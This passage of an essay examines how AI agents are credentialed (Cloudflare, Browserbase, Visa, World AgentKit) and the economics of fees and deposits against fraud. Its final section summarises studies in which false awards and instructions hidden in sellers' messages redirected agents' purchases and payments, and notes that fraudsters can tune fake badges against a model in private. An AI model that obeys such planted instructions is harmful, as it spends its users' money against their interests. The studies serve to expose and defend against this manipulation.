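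The meaning of "verified" has also widened. In August 2025 Cloudflare introduced a separate class, "signed agents", for agents that end users direct. Lee's *The age of agents* lists the first as ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare's own browser service did not then qualify as a verified bot, because its customers decided what it did. "Verified" now covers such services, and a second label, "intermediary", distinguishes them. A site operator who remembers the old meaning and misses the second label will trust these agents too much. Unlike on Twitter, however, the difference is recorded in a field that software can read.

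### Renting a verified identity

When an intermediary signs a request, the site learns which company's software sent it but not which customer is directing the software. Cloudflare calls this problem "transitive trust". A site may trust the company without trusting everybody who uses its software.

Browserbase rents out browsers that AI agents control over the internet. Customers on its "Scale" plan can use "Verified" sessions, which the company's bot-protection partners recognise as legitimate and interrupt with far fewer CAPTCHAs. On another page, Browserbase promises agents "the identity to get past anything the web puts in their way" and says that websites see something they can actually trust. In its guide, the company tells customers to review each site's terms of service but describes no check on what they plan to do. If no such check exists, customers are buying a badge subscription,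 even though the company behind the browser is who it claims to be.

Such a subscription can suffer adverse selection. Suppose a browser company has 9,900 honest customers and 100 abusive ones. Most honest customers visit sites that would admit them anyway, so only 5% of honest customers pay for verified sessions. Sites often block abusive customers, so 20% of those pay. The verified group has 495 honest members and 20 abusive ones, which makes it almost 4% abusive, compared with 1% of all customers. The company can prevent this by monitoring its customers and expelling abusers, but sites can't see whether it does. If a site blocks the company, it also loses the 495 honest visitors. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the end user, which would let sites block individual customers.

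Browserbase warns that a valid signature doesn't grant access and that each website applies its own policy. That is accurate, but sites that outsource the policy to a bot-protection company may never decide for themselves which agents to admit.

### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa announced its scheme in October 2025. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* describes three steps:

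1. Visa vets an agent and gives it a signing key.
2. When the agent visits a shop, it signs a message stating whether it wants to look at products or buy. It can add whether the customer already has an account at the shop, and payment details.
3. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, checks the signature against Visa's register of approved agents.

Visa's signatures and those of Mastercard's rival scheme, Agent Pay, both follow the Web Bot Auth method, according to Lohe and Allen in *Securing agentic commerce*. Visa's version is stricter about reuse. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, each signature can be used only once and nobody can use an agent's authorisation elsewhere.

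Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says that a successful check shows the request comes from "a trustworthy source". That assurance depends on the vetting in the first step, about which Visa has disclosed little. Rubail Birwadker, Visa's head of growth, told VentureBeat that approved agents meet the company's standards for trust and reliability, but did not give the criteria or say whether Visa charges for approval. Visa also declined to say how many agents it had approved or how long vetting takes. A shop can therefore confirm with near certainty that Visa approved an agent, but cannot estimate how often Visa approves a bad one.

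That gap matters more if shops stop doing their own checks. Cloudflare planned a rule that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard bypass a site's other bot defences, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping*. The rule would be convenient for shops, but a fraudster who got one agent approved could reach every shop that had switched the rule on.

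Visa has a reason to vet agents carefully, since shops would abandon the scheme if approved agents cheated them. But it also profits from card payments, so it gains from approving many agents that can shop. Who pays for an agent's mistake is unsettled. VentureBeat asked what would happen if an agent misunderstood its user and made an unauthorised purchase, and Birwadker gave no specifics. If Visa had to cover part of the loss from agents it wrongly approved, it would have the same reason to vet them properly as an insurer that certifies what it insures.

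Shops consult a register that Visa runs, so Visa can presumably withdraw an agent's approval by removing its key. Doing so would block everyone who shops with that agent, including honest customers. Sharing a key among many customers is less of a problem here than sharing is with rented browsers, because each purchase also involves a particular customer's payment details, which a shop can refuse without blocking the agent.

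### Agents with a verified person behind them

World, formerly called Worldcoin, certifies that a real and unique person is behind an agent, but certifies nothing about the agent itself. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the project. It issues people a World ID, and its strictest check scans their irises with a device called the Orb. In March 2026 it launched AgentKit, which lets people delegate their World ID to an AI agent without revealing who they are. Nearly 18 million people had verified themselves by then, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*.

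Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes how Exa, a search engine that charges agents for each request, links agents to the person behind them. The user registers the agent's digital wallet once in a public register called AgentBook. When the agent requests a search, Exa replies with a challenge, which the agent signs with its wallet. Exa then looks up the wallet in AgentBook and gets an anonymous number that stands for the person. That person gets 100 free requests a month for each of two services, shared among all their agents, and Exa charges for any further requests.

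World demonstrated the same principle in June 2026 with a sale of 500 hats, limited to one per verified person. Agents found the shop, applied a discount and completed the orders. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*, creating more agents didn't entitle anyone to more hats.

The credential doesn't show that the person is honest, and the strength of the proof varies. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World ID has three levels, based on a selfie, a government document or an iris scan, and that each company chooses which to require. "Verified human" can therefore mean different things at different sites.

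The proof can also fail to reach the site. Browserbase accepts AgentKit from agents that pay by the session, and gives an Orb-verified person's agent a Verified browser. It checks the proof only when the session starts. The websites the agent then visits can identify the browser as Verified but receive no information about the World ID. Customers on the Scale plan get a Verified browser without this proof, so a site can't distinguish a verified person's agent from a subscriber's. Twitter created the same confusion when it gave vetted and paying accounts the same badge.

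### Who sells a World ID

People can sell or lend a World ID. In 2023 buyers in China, where Worldcoin did not operate, paid as little as $30 for iris scans of people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere, according to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*. Worldcoin replied that the main problem was verified IDs for sale through third-party apps. The blockchain investigator ZachXBT later complained that this black market had weakened the project's proof of humanity, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*.

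Chan and colleagues thought people might hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could ruin its reputation. That concern could deter somebody who uses the ID, but World attracted many people who didn't want one. Instead of charging a fee, it paid them in tokens worth about $50 in 2023. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* quotes a Kenyan in the queue who was registering because "I’m jobless and I’m broke". Somebody who enrols for the money has little reputation to protect and good reason to accept another $30 for the ID.

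The credential still has some use, because a person with a thousand bought IDs had to find a thousand sellers and, at that price, pay them $30,000. The scan makes false identities cost money, although the money goes to the people who sell them rather than to the issuer. The price may have changed since 2023, because World IDs now have more uses and more people hold one.

| | Web Bot Auth | Verified by Cloudflare | Approved by Visa | World AgentKit |
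|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a site learns | The caller holds a certain key | The operator is open about itself and has not abused access | Visa vetted the agent | A unique person stands behind the agent |
| Price for the holder | None in the protocol | No fee mentioned | Undisclosed | Free registration at first, with a reward for early World ID users |
| How others can use it | The operator shares its key | Customers rent sessions | Many people shop with one agent | People sell or lend their World ID |
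| How to stop an abuser | Block the address | Cloudflare delists the bot | Visa removes the key | A site blocks the person's number |

### The case for a price

The best argument for charging for agents' identities is that software can create them in bulk. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur gave that name to attacks in which one party pretends to be many to outvote or outlast everyone else. He showed that such attacks are practically impossible to rule out without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party.

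A system can test newcomers by making each identity solve a hard puzzle, but the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with 1,000 times that participant's computing power can therefore support 1,000 identities. If identities don't have to solve their puzzles at the same time, the attacker can solve them one after another and support any number of identities. A fee is a similar test that uses money instead of computing power. It has to be low enough for the poorest honest user to afford, so someone with 1,000 times as much to spend can buy 1,000 identities.

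Sybil attacks particularly threaten systems that rely on reputation. Base's *Agent registration* describes a public registry where agents publish their own identities and collect ratings that other agents can consult. If registering costs almost nothing, a fraudster can register a hundred agents and have them give one another high ratings.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied how cheats escape a bad reputation by taking a new name. If new names are free, a community can't tell a returning cheat from an honest newcomer, so it can protect itself only by treating all newcomers badly, including the honest ones, until they have proved themselves. A shop does this when it limits new customers to small orders. In their model, no other arrangement does much better while names remain free and replaceable.

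"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" considers entry fees, which make replacing a name expensive but can keep out people who are poor or unsure about joining. It favors free names that nobody can replace. An intermediary would give each person one name for a given community, without knowing which name it was. World's anonymous numbers come close to this. If Exa blocked a person's number, that person couldn't return with a new agent, though they could still buy somebody else's World ID.

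### A fee against a deposit

A refundable deposit makes cheating more expensive without charging honest users as much. A holder who puts down a deposit of D for a year expects it to cost

pD + rD,

where p is the chance of losing the deposit for misconduct and r is the return the money would have earned elsewhere. Everybody pays the second part, but cheats should pay far more of the first.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraudulent identity earns $40 before sites block it and that money earns 5% interest a year. Suppose also that the issuer detects and proves 60% of frauds in time to keep the deposit, and wrongly punishes 1% of honest holders.

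| Price of an identity | Cost to an honest holder | Cost to a fraudster | Fraudster's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 fee | $5 | $5 | $35 |
| $50 fee | $50 | $50 | −$10 |
| $100 deposit | $6 | $65 | −$25 |

The $5 fee barely affects the fraudster. A $50 fee deters the fraudster but costs honest holders ten times as much. The deposit deters the fraudster better than the $50 fee and costs an honest holder about as much as the $5 fee. With the deposit, a fraudster pays almost eleven times as much as an honest holder. Spence's theory requires this difference in cost, which a flat fee can't create.

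The deposit deters fraud only if somebody is likely to catch it. If the issuer proves only 20% of frauds, the $100 deposit costs a fraudster $25 on average and leaves a profit of $15. A fraudster could also behave well for a year, collect the refund and then start cheating, so the issuer should hold the deposit while the identity is in use and for a while afterwards.

A small deposit also doesn't stop rare, lucrative fraud. If an identity can earn $2,000 from one victim, the deposit has to be about $3,100 to deter the fraud, even with a 60% detection rate. Holding that deposit would cost an honest user about $185 a year, and many couldn't raise the money. For purchases of that size, a shop is better off asking for proof of who the customer is.

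Someone also has to decide who forfeits their deposit. An issuer that keeps forfeited deposits gains from each conviction, so the money should go to the victims or to a third party. Competitors might file false complaints. An honest user might lose her deposit because a malicious web page hijacked her agent, which seems harsh but would give her a reason to choose an agent that is hard to hijack. If such mistakes raised the share of honest holders who lose their deposits from 1% to 10%, the yearly cost to an honest holder would rise from $6 to $15.

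None of the schemes described above is known to require such a deposit. They use approval, observation or a limit for each person instead.

### One fee for a million sessions

Musk argued that charging for each account would deter bots. That argument is hard to apply to agent schemes because they usually approve operators, and one payment can cover an enormous number of agents. If an operator pays $10,000 a year for an approved key and its customers run a million sessions that year, the fee comes to one cent a session. If a fraudulent session earns fifty cents on average, the fee is 2% of the earnings.

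The operator's fee would have to exceed $500,000 to remove the fraudsters' profit. A smaller operator with 10,000 honest sessions a year would have to charge more than $50 per session to cover it, so it would close. A large fixed fee would sort operators by size, as with certificates for AI developers.

Charging for each session has the opposite problem, because honest people may use many short-lived agents. Chan and colleagues propose giving every new chat session its own ID. At fifty cents per session, a traveller whose assistant opens forty sessions to compare flights would pay $20 to save perhaps $30 on the ticket, while a fraudster with one profitable target needs only one session.

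Limiting what each person can gain avoids both problems. At Exa, somebody with forty agents gets the same free allowance as somebody with one, so honest users aren't charged extra for having many agents, and fraudsters don't benefit from adding more. The limit works as long as one person's share is worth less than the price of using someone else's identity. If a search were worth a cent, Exa's 200 free requests would be worth $2 a month, and a World ID bought for $30 would take 15 months to pay for itself. But if each of the 500 hats could be resold at a profit of $100, a dealer who bought ten World IDs at $30 each would make $700.

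A site can combine the methods. It might let any agent read its pages, ask for a signature before allowing thousands of requests, and require a deposit or a verified person before giving out something scarce. Chan and colleagues similarly recommend asking for IDs when agents move large sums or contact people, while generally still letting agents without IDs use services.

### When the reader is an agent

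Agents also read credentials. In an example from South and colleagues, a hospital's agent sends a patient's claim to an insurer's agent, which has to make sure no impostor is submitting false bills. A shopping agent has to choose among sellers that display ratings, awards and badges.

In the hospital's case, an ordinary program can check a cryptographic signature the same way every time, and a logo has no effect on the result. But a badge on a shop's page is only a picture or a few words, so the language model that controls the agent has to judge whether it is credible, as a person would.

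*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested how AI agents choose products, using a mock online store called ACES. In each test, an AI model that can interpret images looked at the page and picked a product. The researchers randomly varied features such as position, price, ratings and labels, so they could attribute differences in how often agents chose a product to those features. Agents chose a product more often when it carried the store's endorsement and less often when it was labelled as sponsored. They also favoured products in the top row, and the strength of all these preferences varied between models.

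The endorsements in the experiment contained no information, because the researchers had assigned them at random. Trusting them was still reasonable, since a real store may know which products its customers return. More encouragingly, the agents penalized a product when a label revealed that its seller had paid for its position, whereas people in the badge experiment by Powers and colleagues showed no clear reaction to a fee. But a store that sold its endorsement would be unlikely to label it as sponsored, and an agent that saw only the endorsement would reward the seller for buying it.

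*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market from Microsoft in which customers' agents search for businesses, question them, negotiate and pay, while other agents act for the businesses. The researchers gave some businesses false credentials, such as invented restaurant awards, and other persuasion tactics. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them, but two small open models paid more to the businesses that made such claims. Instructions hidden in a business's messages were more dangerous, and could redirect payments even with some models that had ignored the false awards.

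The models also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as having a better product. An agent that does this never compares sellers' credentials, so an honest seller gains nothing from having an excellent one. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer agents may be harder to fool.

Even so, a million customers whose agents use the same model share its weaknesses, whereas a false badge fools only some human readers because they make different mistakes. This difference is likely to last. A fraudster can also test a fake award in private, changing it until the model accepts it, before any customer sees it. Suppose eight similar products compete for 100,000 purchases by agents, and a false award raises one product's share from 12.5% to 17.5%. The seller gains 5,000 sales, worth $25,000 at $5 each, and pays only for some test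 runs.

The same uniformity makes mistakes easier to correct. If a developer learns that its model trusts a false badge, it can correct the model for all its users at once, whereas many people still misread Twitter's badge almost a year after its meaning changed.

A safer design would have ordinary software check a seller's credentials before the language model sees them. The software would confirm the signature, check that the issuer hadn't withdrawn the credential and discard any award it couldn't confirm. South and colleagues recommend a similar split for permissions, with software enforcing exact rules and the model handling the language. The agent would still need to know what each issuer checks, because a valid signature from Visa or Cloudflare shows who issued a credential but not how many bad applicants the issuer rejected.
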